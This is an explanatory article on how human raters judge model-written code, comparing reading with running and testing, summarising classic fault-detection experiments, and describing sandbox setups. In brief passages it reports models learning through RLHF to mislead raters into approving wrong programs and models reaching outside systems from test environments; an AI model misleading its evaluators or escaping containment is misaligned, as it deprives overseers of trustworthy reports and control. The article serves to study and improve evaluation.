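# Letting human raters run code and tests when judging model-written programs

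## What a rater of model-written code has to decide

In human evaluation of model-written code, developers pay or ask people, called raters, to judge programs written by a large language model. The developers use these judgements to compare models and train new ones. Some raters only read the program. Others also run it or try it on inputs they choose, but it isn't fully settled how much this improves their judgements.

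### The job

A rater starts from a specification, the statement of what the program should do. This is usually a request in ordinary language, a sentence or a paragraph long, and it is often incomplete. The rater also gets one or two programs and, in many set-ups, a time limit.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had raters judge one program at a time. The raters were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the code. They rated their confidence that the program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. A right answer at full confidence earned nine dollars and a wrong one earned one dollar. Answering 50% earned two dollars, an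 amount set to discourage noncommittal answers.

In the two-program form, the rater picks the better program. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, had 18 software developers compare programs on a criterion such as correctness, speed or security, with three developers judging each pair. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, so a pair took 23.4 minutes of human time. More thorough work takes longer. The contractors who wrote code reviews for McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, needed a median of about fifty minutes per review.

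*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website built on the same comparison. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, the site runs both programs, and the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both bad". The visitor can also vote separately on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design.

A choice between two programs is relative, so a rater can honestly prefer one even if both are wrong. Raters can click "both bad" in this case, but Zhuo and colleagues code that answer as a tie when they compute their ranking of models, so two broken programs count the same as two good ones. Raters may also prefer a program for reasons other than correctness. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) collected 300 ratings in which developers compared a ChatGPT answer with one from the programming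 forum Stack Overflow. The developers preferred ChatGPT's answer 203 times, and their preferences were only weakly related to whether they thought that answer was correct. The paper suggests that both answers were often correct, so the developers had to choose on other grounds. Even so, developers' preference for a program doesn't establish that it works.

### Where the verdict goes

Developers usually train a language model on raters' verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgements on a set of outputs, train a separate reward model to imitate those judgements, and then adjust the language model until its outputs score well with the reward model. This score is a proxy reward that replaces fresh human judgements, which would cost too much to gather at every step of training.

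Whether a program is correct, whether a rater thinks it is correct, and whether it receives a high proxy reward are separate questions. Training directly optimizes only the proxy reward. One rater's occasional slip probably has little effect among thousands of verdicts, but a blind spot that many raters share will carry over to the reward model, and training can then favour programs that exploit it. Wen and colleagues found that raters approved wrong programs more often after training of this kind. McAleese and colleagues call the human capacity to evaluate output a fundamental limit on RLHF.

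### A fault that one run does not show

It helps to have a concrete blind spot in view. McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. Here is a correct answer, followed by a version with a deliberately inserted mistake:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

Both versions read plausibly, and the faulty one is, if anything, tidier. In the correct version, Python evaluates the inner `[]` on each pass and builds *n* separate empty lists, while in the faulty version it builds one empty list and repeats a reference to it *n* times. The Python documentation's *Built-in Types* page states that repetition does not copy the items. The official example of this long-standing mistake, which Python's *Issue #23406* reworded, comes with the remark that it "often haunts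 new Python programmers".

A fault is the mistake in the code itself, and it produces a wrong result only on some inputs. This one stays hidden through several quite reasonable checks:

| What the rater does | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Prints `n_lists(3)` | `[[], [], []]` | `[[], [], []]` |
| Asks Python whether `n_lists(3)` equals `[[], [], []]` | yes | yes |
| Makes one list and appends 3 to it | `[[3]]` | `[[3]]` |
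| Makes three lists and replaces the first with `[3]` | `[[3], [], []]` | `[[3], [], []]` |
| Makes three lists and appends 3 to the first | `[[3], [], []]` | `[[3], [3], [3]]` |

Something goes wrong only in the last row, where the rater has changed one list in place and all three have changed because they are the same list.

The example shows that reading, running and testing are different acts. A reader who knows Python's rule can find the fault in seconds without running anything, but one who doesn't has little to go on. A rule of thumb such as "distrust the asterisk" won't help, because some uses of the asterisk are safe. Batchelder, in *Names and values*, builds a game board of eight rows and uses the asterisk only inside each row, `[0] * 8`, where it is harmless because a number cannot change in place. The board breaks when a second asterisk repeats the whole row.

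A rater who runs `n_lists` once and looks at the result sees no error message and exactly the output they hoped for, which makes them more confident but no better informed. A single run is still useful because it exposes many other faults. For example, it would be enough to catch the fault in `reverse_list`, a second function in the same illustration. The body of that function is `input_list[:-1:]`, so given `[1, 2, 3]` it returns `[1, 2]`, dropping the last item and reversing nothing.

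Testing requires a test case, which is an input together with the output the program should give for it. Somebody has to know or work out the expected output before the program can pass or fail. The second row of the table is a valid test case, and the faulty program passes it. To catch the fault, the rater has to think of changing one list in place and know beforehand that the other two should stay empty. Someone who tried the append without a firm expectation might see `[[3], [3], [3]]` and suppose that Python lists behave this way, as they do in this program.

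The request is for a list of *n* lists, with no requirement that they be separate. The shared version works if the caller only reads the lists or replaces them whole, so a rater who rejects it is guessing what the requester wants. The guess is very safe here, since people who ask for several lists nearly always mean to fill them with different things, but the rater couldn't have learned this by running the code.

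### Two ways to be wrong

A rater who approves `[[]] * n` has produced a false positive, which is an incorrect program judged correct. The opposite mistake is a false rejection, a correct program judged incorrect. Running code can prevent false rejections, but it can also cause them. The rater may work out the wrong expected output, or may lack a library the program needs and mistake the resulting error for a fault in the program.

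The false positive rate is the share of incorrect programs that raters approve, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that they reject. It's worth keeping the two apart, because the overall error rate mixes them in proportions that have nothing to do with the rater. If a fraction *q* of the programs is incorrect, then

error rate = *q* × (false positive rate) + (1 − *q*) × (false rejection rate).

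A rater with a false positive rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10% errs on 20% of programs when half of them are incorrect. When four fifths are incorrect, the error rate rises to 26%, though the rater is just as good. Either rate alone is also easy to game, since a rater who rejects everything never produces a false positive.

To count these mistakes, a researcher needs to know which programs are correct. The usual tool is a reference suite, a larger set of test cases that the rater does not see. Wen and colleagues took their problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with an average of 34 tests per problem, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. A reference suite can also have gaps. If it checked `n_lists` only by comparing its output with `[[], [], []]`, the faulty version would pass, and the researcher would wrongly count it as a mistake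 when a rater spotted the problem.

### Why a person decides at all

If a trustworthy reference test suite exists, a computer can run it, which leaves little for a rater to do. Studies of raters use problems with such suites because the researchers use the test results to check the raters' judgments. Raters matter most where no suite exists, which covers much of what people ask for. Visitors to the BigCodeArena site asked for websites, games and diagrams, among other things, and nobody has written down the expected output for a request such as a pleasant photo gallery. McAleese and colleagues likewise say they want a method for open-ended tasks that have no ground-truth reward.

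Even when a test suite could be written, running it may be impractical. Liu and colleagues note that the program may be a fragment, may need particular hardware or exact versions of other software, and takes time and computing resources to run. A human rater faces some of these obstacles too, but can at least read a fragment that will not run.

Raters also have to judge qualities other than correct output. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) divides what people want from code into preferences with an objectively verifiable best answer (correctness, security, freedom from "code smells", meaning symptoms of deeper problems) and preferences without one (efficiency, complexity, conciseness). This division is debatable, since Liu and colleagues treat efficiency as verifiable and measure it by counting processor instructions. The count establishes which of two programs did less work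 on the inputs they tried, but not whether the saving is worth a page of harder code. Programmers' judgments of a program's value do track automatic measures to some degree. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022) gathered 552 annotations from 46 participants, whose ratings of value, accuracy and effort correlated significantly both with whether the code worked and with its edit similarity, a measure of likeness between texts.

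Humans can judge poorly even when a question needs human judgement. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, three developers picked the right program in each pair by majority vote, and scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. The security score is close to guessing because the developers called 73.9% of those pairs equally secure, and each tie earned half a point. The developers' notes suggest that the scores differed partly because they could check correctness by trying the program out, but needed specialist knowledge to judge speed and security. This is consistent with the idea that running code helps, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the three sets of pairs also differed in difficulty and source.

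Zhuo and colleagues make the stronger claim that seeing a program run is essential for reliable human judgement, but they tested language models as judges and had no group of people who only read the code. When they gave the models execution results such as logs and screenshots, GPT-4o's agreement with human votes rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Most of the other models also improved, though one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The human votes all came from sessions in which code had been run, so part of the gain may simply be that the models could now see what the voters had seen.

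Most of the recent work also lacks a comparison group of similar raters who could not run the code. All the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run the programs, and so could the contractors of McAleese and colleagues. Their mistakes are good evidence of what raters still miss when they can run code, but measuring how much running it helps would require that comparison. The practical question is then under what conditions running the code lowers the false positive rate, how much time it takes, and how many false rejections it causes.

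## Reading or running: what controlled experiments found

Software engineering offers a rough precedent for the comparison that recent studies of raters lack. Since the 1970s, researchers have given programmers small programs with several faults and counted how many faults they found by reading the code and how many by running it. These experiments mostly kept the two activities separate, so they don't measure what running adds to reading. They are still useful evidence about which faults each activity catches and how much effort each takes.

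### How the participants looked for faults

Three techniques recur in these experiments. In one of them, code reading by stepwise abstraction, the reader writes down what each of the smallest pieces of the program computes, then combines these notes into descriptions of larger and larger pieces. Once the notes describe the whole program, the reader compares them with the specification.

In functional testing, the tester works from the specification without looking at the code. They group inputs that the program should treat alike, pick some from each group and from the boundaries between groups, run the program on them, and check the outputs against the specification.

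In structural testing, the tester studies the code and chooses inputs meant to execute every statement at least once. In a stricter version, called branch testing, the tester tries to produce every outcome of each decision in the code.

One of the programs used by Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, shows how the techniques differ. It manages lists of up to five numbers, and its specification says that a request for the first element of an empty list should return zero. The routine had a fault, which looks like this in Python:

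```python
def first(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return 0
    return items[0]
```

A reader who summarises this routine writes something like "returns zero if the list has one element or none", which doesn't match the specification. A functional tester who treats a one-element list as a boundary case enters `[7]`, expects 7 and sees 0. A structural tester can easily miss the fault, because testing an empty list and a two-element list executes every line, and the routine gives the right answer for both.

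### The NASA experiment

In the earliest experiments, reading did no better than testing. According to Basili and Selby, Hetzel compared reading in the 1970s with functional testing and with a "selective" method that combined functional testing, structural testing and reading. Reading was less effective than the other two, which were equally effective. In 1978, Myers compared functional testing, three-person code reviews and a control group. He found no difference in effectiveness, but calculated that the reviews were less cost-effective than testing.

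Basili and Selby studied 74 people in three groups between 1982 and 1984. Two groups were advanced students at the University of Maryland, and the third was 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors, who averaged ten years' experience. The four programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a list package and a database of bibliographic references. They were between 145 and 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total. Programmers had made many of these faults during development, and the researchers added others that they considered typical.

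Each participant used a different technique on each of three programs. Readers had the specification and the uncommented source code. Functional testers had the specification and a way to run the program. Structural testers had the source code, a way to run it and a description of the input format. They received the specification only after running their tests, and then compared their outputs with it.

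| Average number of faults found per program | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |
| 32 professionals, 1984 | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |

Reading was also the quickest method for the professionals, even though they mainly used functional testing at work. They found 3.33 faults an hour by reading, 1.84 by functional testing and 1.82 by structural testing.

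Reading's advantage over functional testing is less certain than the main result suggests. Basili and Selby's statistical test compared reading with the average of the two testing methods, and structural testing lowers that average. Professionals who read the code found 0.62 more faults per program than those who used functional testing, but in both student groups the functional testers found slightly more than the readers. The professionals' reading speeds also varied so much that the standard deviation was larger than the average.

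Basili and Selby's experiment helps explain how testing fails. They recorded every input that the testers tried, so they could work out which faults had produced visibly wrong output. On average, 68% of the faults had done so, and the testers noticed about 70% of these. Together, these figures imply that the testers noticed just under half of all faults. Better inputs would expose more faults, but wouldn't help testers notice wrong output that was already in front of them. Executing more of the program didn't help much either. The professionals' tests executed 97% of the statements on average, and coverage didn't correlate with the number of faults found.

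The professionals also estimated that they had found 75% of the faults on average, but they had actually found about 50%. Readers' estimates correlated with their actual results at 0.79 and structural testers' at 0.57, but functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, adds that over 90% of the participants thought functional testing had worked best. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that a rater's confidence after running a program is a poor guide to whether the program is correct.

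Basili explains the conflict with Hetzel and Myers by saying that their readers simply read, while his followed a defined technique. This is plausible, but technique alone was not enough at NASA. When the laboratory where he worked made reading part of its normal process, the number of defects hardly changed. Basili suspected that people read less carefully when they expected later tests to catch their mistakes. A further experiment supported him. Developers who could not test afterwards read more effectively than those who knew they could. If raters behave the same way, the option to run code could make their reading worse, which would offset part of the benefit.

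### Later experiments with different results

Kamsties and Lott used the same three techniques on C programs in 1995. Their participants were third- and fourth-year students at the University of Kaiserslautern, 27 in one run and 23 in another, though only 15 of the 23 remained on the last day. Students also had to trace each failure back to its cause, which Basili and Selby had not asked of their testers. Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues report in *Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques* that the techniques were equally effective for people with little experience of either the language or the techniques, as long as time was not an important concern. They also report that participants were most efficient with functional testing. This efficiency result may be unreliable, because Vallespir and colleagues attribute the same finding to Basili and Selby,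 whose own figures contradict it.

*Detection or isolation of defects?* (Runeson and Andrews, 2003) distinguished noticing that a program misbehaves from finding the fault responsible. Testers noticed significantly more defects than people who inspected the code, but the inspectors found the cause of a larger share of the defects they noticed. A rater who only accepts or rejects a program can stop after noticing a defect. Finding the cause matters more when the rater has to explain the verdict or is unsure whether odd output comes from a fault in the program or a mistake in the test.

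*Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments* (Runeson, Stefik and Andrews, 2014) compares this experiment with two later ones. In all three, each participant inspected one program and tested another, and every program contained nine faults.

| Average per participant | 2003, 30 students | 2005, 14 students | 2008, 22 student interns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected by inspection | 2.43 | 2.93 | 2.46 |
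| Faults detected by testing | 3.27 | 3.00 | 0.82 |
| Causes located by inspection | 2.20 | 2.64 | 2.32 |
| Causes located by testing | 2.63 | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Minutes spent on inspection | 105 | 93 | 115 |
| Minutes spent on testing | 115 | 152 | 117 |

In 2003, inspectors located the cause of about 90% of the faults they detected and testers about 80%. The testers had detected more faults, so they still located slightly more causes in total.

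The 2005 experiment was meant to be an exact repeat, with the same researchers, university course, programs and instructions. This time the testers spent over 60% longer than the inspectors and found almost the same number of faults, so the inspectors found more faults per hour (1.94 against 1.20). The researchers had not planned any difference in time. Participants could start when they liked within a window, nobody monitored them closely, and the testers kept working for longer.

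The 2008 experiment reversed the original result, with inspection detecting three times as many faults as testing. A different team ran it at Åbo Akademi in Finland with new programs, one for collecting data on a spacecraft and one for smart cards. The team inserted the faults by hand, let participants read informally, and enforced a two-hour limit. Runeson and colleagues could not establish which of these changes caused the reversal. One possibility is that the interns needed much of their two hours to write and run tests in an unfamiliar framework, while readers could start immediately.

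The study with the most participants appears to have the clearest result. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, Juristo, Vegas and colleagues ran the same experiment eight times with 455 students in Spain and Uruguay. They used three C programs of 146 to 209 lines, each with seven faults. Functional testing by equivalence partitioning, which divides inputs into classes, scored 79%, branch testing 78% and code reading 47%. Reading came last in all six runs that included it.

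These percentages measure different things. Testers succeeded if they wrote a test case that would expose the fault, even if they didn't notice the wrong output, whereas readers had to report the fault. At the Uruguayan site, students had no computers and never ran their tests. If testers had noticed only 70% of the visible failures, as testers did in Basili and Selby's experiment, the 79% would fall to about 55%, and testing's lead over reading would shrink from 32 percentage points to about eight. The experiment is therefore good evidence that students can devise inputs that expose faults, but weaker evidence that they find more faults by running code than by reading it.

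### Why the results conflict

The disagreement extends beyond one or two odd experiments. *What do we know about Defect Detection Methods?* (Runeson, Andersson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed ten experiments and two case studies and found the results often inconclusive. It still recommended testing for code, and inspection for requirements and designs.

Part of the explanation is that the program can matter more than the technique. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment found an average of 5.22 of the seven faults in the list package (75%), but only 3.41 of the twelve in the database program (28%). Reading's advantage over the average of the two testing methods was smaller, at 16 percentage points. Juristo and colleagues also found that reading's results depended on the program. Reading was only slightly worse than testing on one program but much worse on the other two. The first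 program closely resembled one of the others, and the researchers could not explain the difference in results.

Skill has some effect, but less than one might expect. Basili and Selby's most experienced professionals found 5.00 faults per program and their least experienced found 3.90. Across all participants, years of experience correlated 0.22 with faults found and 0.41 with faults found per hour, so experience was more closely tied to speed than to thoroughness. Some techniques also require particular skills. Branch testing did worse than functional testing in Uruguay, where the students had hardly any programming experience and would have struggled to design tests from source code. Training and motivation may matter too, since Juristo and colleagues saw lower scores at two sites where students received only short refresher tutorials and their grades depended little on the results.

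Time complicates these comparisons most. Testing appears better in the 2003 experiment by number of faults found, but the difference in faults found per hour was not statistically significant. In the 2005 experiment, the two methods found similar numbers of faults but at different rates. In an earlier analysis of the same three experiments, *A comparative analysis of three replicated experiments comparing inspection and unit testing*, Runeson, Stefik and colleagues (2011) concluded that differences in materials and participants were larger than the difference between the two methods, especially for the time taken. An experiment on raters would have the same difficulty if raters who could run code were free to take longer.

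### Which faults each technique finds

Basili and Selby sorted their 34 faults into six classes. An initialization fault gives a variable or data structure the wrong starting value. A computation fault produces a wrong value in a calculation, and a control fault sends the program down the wrong path. An interface fault comes from a wrong assumption about something outside the faulty part of the program. A data fault is a misuse of a data structure, such as a wrong index. Cosmetic faults are clerical mistakes. The percentages below are averages over all three groups of participants.

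| Class (number of faults) | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization (2) | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Computation (8) | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Control (7) | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Interface (13) | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Data (3) | 21% | 28% | 27% |
| Cosmetic (1) | 17% | 8% | 8% |

Reading found significantly more interface faults than either kind of testing, and functional testing found significantly more control faults than either of the other techniques. Two of the faults help explain these results. The database program used the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of its input, so it ignored any real record with that key and everything after it. A reader could see the special value in the code, but a tester would have to think of trying that one key out of more than 17,000. The text formatter printed an unwanted blank before the first word of nearly every text.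 Almost any run would show this control fault, but a reader would have to follow the program's logic through several steps to predict it.

The researchers also separated faults of commission, where existing code is wrong, from faults of omission, where needed code is missing. Readers found 56% of the omissions, functional testers 61% and structural testers 39%. The low figure for structural testing makes sense because structural testers choose inputs to exercise the existing code, which can't exercise code the programmer forgot to write. Readers and functional testers start from, or return to, a specification that mentions the missing behaviour.

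One fault can also hide another when you run a program. If the program stops early or prints the wrong thing, a fault further along may never show. Vallespir and colleagues report that an experiment by Juristo and Vegas with 196 students found that such hiding affected reading less than testing.

However, a fault's class is a weak predictor of whether a rater will catch it. Some classes contain only a few faults, and Basili and Selby acknowledge that another analyst might have sorted them differently. Juristo and colleagues put the same types of fault in each of their programs and found that faults of the same type were easy to detect in one program and hard in another. Their two testing techniques also did equally well on every type. The ZZZ example probably generalises better than the label "interface fault". Reading works better when the code contains a visible special case that few inputs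 would trigger, and running works better when ordinary inputs produce a wrong result through logic that is hard to follow by eye.

### Combining the two

A person who both reads and runs code should find more faults if the two methods find different ones. Runeson and Andrews drew this conclusion from their experiment, and the 2006 review also suggests the methods may be complementary. Juristo and colleagues recommend combining reading with one of the testing techniques because the results of reading depend heavily on the fault.

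There is less direct evidence that combining reading and testing helps. Hetzel's selective method included both and did no better than functional testing alone. Runeson and colleagues (2014) describe an experiment in which Laitenberger combined inspection with structural testing and concluded that the gains were limited.

Two people find different faults even when they use the same technique, so a difference between the faults found by readers and testers may not be due to technique. In one NASA project, two developers trained in stepwise abstraction each read all the code, and only 26% of the faults were found by both. Basili took this to mean they had not applied the technique well, but it also means the second reader contributed a lot. Across Basili and Selby's three groups, reading and functional testing each found about 55% of the faults. If two people each find 55% independently, they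 find about 80% between them, whether or not they use the same technique. A fair trial of combining techniques would therefore compare one reader and one tester with two readers and with two testers, or compare one person who does both with one who spends the same total time on a single technique.

Combining reading and running should help most with faults that nearly all raters miss for the same reason. If testers of the database program never think to try the key ZZZ, they will all approve it and adding more testers will do little, but one careful reader might catch the fault. Since a reward model can learn raters' shared blind spots, it makes sense to have at least some raters both read and run the code, even though the experiments haven't shown that this raises the average number of faults found by much.

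### How far this applies to raters

A closer comparison would be modern code review, in which a developer examines a colleague's proposed change, often by reading it on a screen, before it becomes part of a shared program. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 compares reviewers who run the code or its tests with similar reviewers who only read it. The evidence on people therefore still comes largely from the older experiments, whose participants had a job that differed from a rater's in several ways.

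A rater usually has the source code and can run it, so they can try an input that reaches a suspicious line or look for the cause of a strange output. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the functional testers never saw the source and the readers never ran anything. Hetzel's selective method comes closest to how a rater works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of letting someone who is already reading the code run it too.

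The participants were also trying to find as many faults as they could, while a rater may need only one to reject a program. Suppose a person has an even chance of finding any given fault, independently of the others. That person has about a 0.2% chance of missing every fault in a program with nine, and so would almost certainly reject it, but has a 50% chance of approving a program with only one. People who find half the faults on average can therefore have very different false positive rates, depending on how many faults each incorrect program contains.

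False rejections are harder to estimate because none of the programs was correct. In the three experiments that Runeson and colleagues compared, participants reported about as many nonexistent faults as real ones. Most of the false reports were vague guesses, and participants weren't penalized for them. A rater who treated every such guess as a real fault would reject many correct programs. Running the code could settle some of these guesses, but the experiments didn't measure how often it did.

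Basili and Selby's professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program, about sixteen times as long as the ten minutes that Wen and colleagues gave their raters. Stepwise abstraction is practical for a function of twenty lines, but a rater with ten minutes could not apply it properly to a program of several hundred lines. The NASA participants shared large computers and ran their test program only about five times per session on average, while a rater today can often change an input and see the result within seconds. This faster feedback probably makes running more attractive than the 1984 figures imply, as long as someone has already set up the environment.

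The older specifications were also more detailed than a typical request to a language model. The specification for the list package states what should happen when a list is empty and when it already has five elements. Readers and testers could look up the right answer in these cases, but a rater who receives a one-sentence request often has to decide what it should be. This affects both reading and testing, because a reader needs something to compare the code with and a tester needs an expected output.

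Finally, the faults in these experiments were either programmers' accidental mistakes or typical examples that researchers had inserted. None of the programs had been selected because earlier readers or testers approved them. Training on raters' verdicts can introduce this kind of selection, which would tend to leave faults that raters find hard to see, so detection rates would probably be lower than in the older experiments. The ranking of reading and running could also change, because training on verdicts from people who only read would favor code that looks readable, while training on verdicts from people who ran a few simple inputs would favor code that gets those inputs right.

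## Setting up a safe environment in which raters can run code

A rater can try a new input within seconds only if an environment for running the program is already set up. The setup affects the rater's verdict as well as their safety. If the environment lacks something a correct program needs, the program fails and the rater may reject it. An environment can also be so convenient that the rater never sees a fault.

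### Isolation and limits

Model-written code can delete files, send data elsewhere or fill up a disk, usually by mistake. Raters therefore need to run it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other files, machines and the network. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had reached outside systems from test environments, so a rating team shouldn't assume that its own sandbox will contain the code.

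On BigCodeArena, the public voting site, Zhuo and colleagues run each program in a fresh container, an isolated set of files and processes on a remote machine. For an automatic benchmark based on the site's data, they built a local version of this setup in which programs have few system privileges and no administrator rights. They acknowledge that they still can't fully rule out harmful code.

Using a fresh container for each program also prevents files left by one program from affecting the rater's judgment of another. Suppose one program saves its results in `totals.csv`, and a second program reads that file without creating it. In a shared folder, the second program works only if the rater runs it after the first.

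Blocking network access completely is safest, but many programs then can't download the libraries they need. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it tests AI agents in an environment that blocks network access except to an approved list of package registries, the public collections that host these libraries. A correct program that needs another site, such as one that fetches today's weather, would still fail there.

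One solution is to imitate the outside service. *SCCGBench* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a virtual environment to test model-written code that calls web services. The environment captured each request and compared its host, route and method with the correct ones. In a small check against real services, requests that passed this comparison got a success response in 95 of 104 attempts. But five of nine requests that had failed the comparison also got a success response, because they reached a different route on the same host. A rater with an open network connection would have seen those five responses and might have approved the programs.

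Time and memory limits stop a program that loops forever or uses up the machine's memory. If they are too tight, a correct program working through a large input looks as if it has hung. When Anthropic tested AI agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, scores differed by six percentage points between the most and least generous set-ups. Agents install software and run tests repeatedly, so the effect on a rater who runs one short function is probably smaller.

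For version 4.0 of its benchmark, the Terminal-Bench team first ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they should need, then chose limits that didn't change the results. A rating team could do the same with a few programs it already knows to be correct.

### Libraries, data and random numbers

A missing library can make a correct program look broken. BigCodeArena comes with 101 popular Python packages, reads each program's import statements to find others, and lets visitors change the list. This covers most cases, but having the wrong version of a library can also cause errors. The site's template includes version 1.26 of NumPy, a library for numerical work. A correct program that finds the area under a curve with `np.trapezoid` would fail there, because NumPy only added that function in version 2.0. The rater would see an error about a missing function and could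 reasonably conclude that the model had made it up.

Programs that need keyboard input can also fail in a sandbox. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) ran 450 model-written scripts in a sandbox that raised an end-of-file error whenever a script asked for typed input. The researchers had told the models not to write such scripts, so the scripts were at fault. Without that instruction, a correct quiz program would fail in the same way.

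Zhuo and colleagues avoid many of these failures by telling the models about the sandbox. Their instructions rule out keyboard input in plain scripts, programs split across several files, and images from the web. Raters therefore see programs written to suit the sandbox, which may differ from what the same models would write for someone's own computer.

For languages such as C++ and Java, the model is also instructed to include example test cases and print the results. This is convenient, but a rater who only runs the program sees it work on inputs the model wrote. The sample data should come from someone else and include the awkward cases that the specification mentions.

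A task in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows why the choice of sample data matters. Participants had to compute statistics from a table of small, medium and large dogs, replacing each missing value with the average for dogs of that size. Suppose the table holds two small dogs weighing 5 and 7 kg, two large dogs weighing 30 and 34 kg, and a third small dog with no recorded weight. A correct program would fill in 6 kg, but one that averages all the dogs would fill in 19 kg. If the sample table had no missing values, both programs would print the same statistics, and the rater could not tell them apart by running them.

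A program that uses random numbers can give different results each time it runs. Computers usually generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. If two models each write a simulation and the rater runs each one once, one result may look better only by luck. A fresh container doesn't by itself fix the seed, although Zhuo and colleagues say that fresh containers make their results deterministic.

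Some programs behave randomly without any obvious reason to. Consider a function that should return the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a word, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there is a tie. In "banana", `an` and `na` each appear twice, so the answer is `an`. A model might write this, where `pairs` is the list of all the pairs in the word:

```python
max(set(pairs), key=pairs.count)
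```

This line returns whichever of the tied pairs comes first in a Python set, and the order of strings in a set can change each time Python starts. One rater may see `an` and approve the program while another sees `na` and rejects it. The environment can prevent this by fixing a setting called `PYTHONHASHSEED`, so that everyone gets the same result. But if that result is `an`, everyone will approve a faulty program. It makes sense to fix the seed so that raters can reproduce what they saw, and then repeat the run with a few other seeds.

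### What reaches the screen

A program running in a container with no screen can draw a chart correctly without the rater seeing it. BigCodeArena's Python environment intercepts the common plotting libraries to capture their pictures. The site also displays web pages and games that visitors can use. A still image would not be enough to judge these, because a form looks the same whether or not its submit button works. Zhuo and colleagues list this limitation as a weakness of their AI judges, which saw only a screenshot of each page as it first appeared.

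Raters also need the full text of any error, and they need to be able to tell errors from harmless warnings. Even then, the same symptom can have two explanations:

| What the rater sees | Possible fault in the program | Possible problem with the environment |
|---|---|---|
| "No module named ..." | The model invented the library | Nobody installed the library |
| A missing-file error | The program expects a file that the request never mentioned | Nobody supplied the file that the request mentioned |
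| The run stops at the time limit | The program loops forever | The limit is too short for the data |
| No output | The program never displays its result | Nothing captures the chart |

In their automatic benchmark, Zhuo and colleagues told the AI judge not to penalize a program when the environment caused the failure, and to judge it by reading the code instead. The same rule would be sensible for human raters, but they would then be comparing a program they have run with one they have only read. If there is time, it is better to repair the environment and run the program again. If there isn't, an answer such as "could not run" would at least keep these cases from entering the training data as rejections.

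### A Run button or a live display

Raters may not run the code even in a well-prepared environment. Ferdowsi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which programmers more often skimmed a model's suggestions than ran them, because running them took longer and interrupted their work. Their own experiment tested whether people judge code better when they can see what it does with less effort.

An editor called LEAP lists five suggested programs beside the user's code. When the user previews a suggestion, boxes appear next to its lines with the values that each variable takes as the program runs. The boxes update after every edit. LEAP was tested with 17 participants, of whom 15 were students and two were professional engineers. Eight used this version, and the other nine used the same editor without the boxes but with a Run button and a panel for printed output.

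Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and all saw the same suggestions. Two of the five suggestions were correct for the table of dogs, and none was correct for the most frequent pair of letters, or bigram. Participants had to submit a working program, so they could edit a suggestion as well as judge it. The researchers counted a validation as successful if the participant submitted a correct program or ran out of time while repairing a fault they had correctly identified.

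All six failed validations were in the Run-button group, three on each task, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .206 on each task). If the display made no difference and three of the 17 people were going to fail a task anyway, all three would land in the same group about one time in five. One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people with a Run button failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with the live display. The same test gives *p* ≈ .03 for that comparison, but the researchers didn't plan it, and it mixes two kinds of failure. The three failures on the bigram task were false positives. In the other three, participants ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right.

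The three false positives all came from the same oversight. Each participant accepted a program that counted the pairs correctly but didn't break ties alphabetically. Here is a simplified version of such a program:

```python
def dominant_bigram(s):
    # ties go to the alphabetically first bigram
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(s) - 1):
        pair = s[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
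    best = 0
    for pair in counts:
        if counts[pair] >= best:
            best, answer = counts[pair], pair
    return answer
```

For "banana", the program returns `na`, the last of the tied pairs, when it should return `an`. Someone who sees only `na` has to count the pairs by hand to notice the error. A live display also shows `counts` as `{'ba': 1, 'an': 2, 'na': 2}`, which makes the tie visible.

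The input in the experiment also contained a tie between two equally common pairs, which was hard to spot at a glance. One of the three participants never ran the code. The other two ran a single suggestion on the given input and didn't notice the tie. One of them also said the comments were a key reason for choosing that suggestion. Its opening comment mentioned alphabetical tie-breaking, but the code didn't break ties alphabetically.

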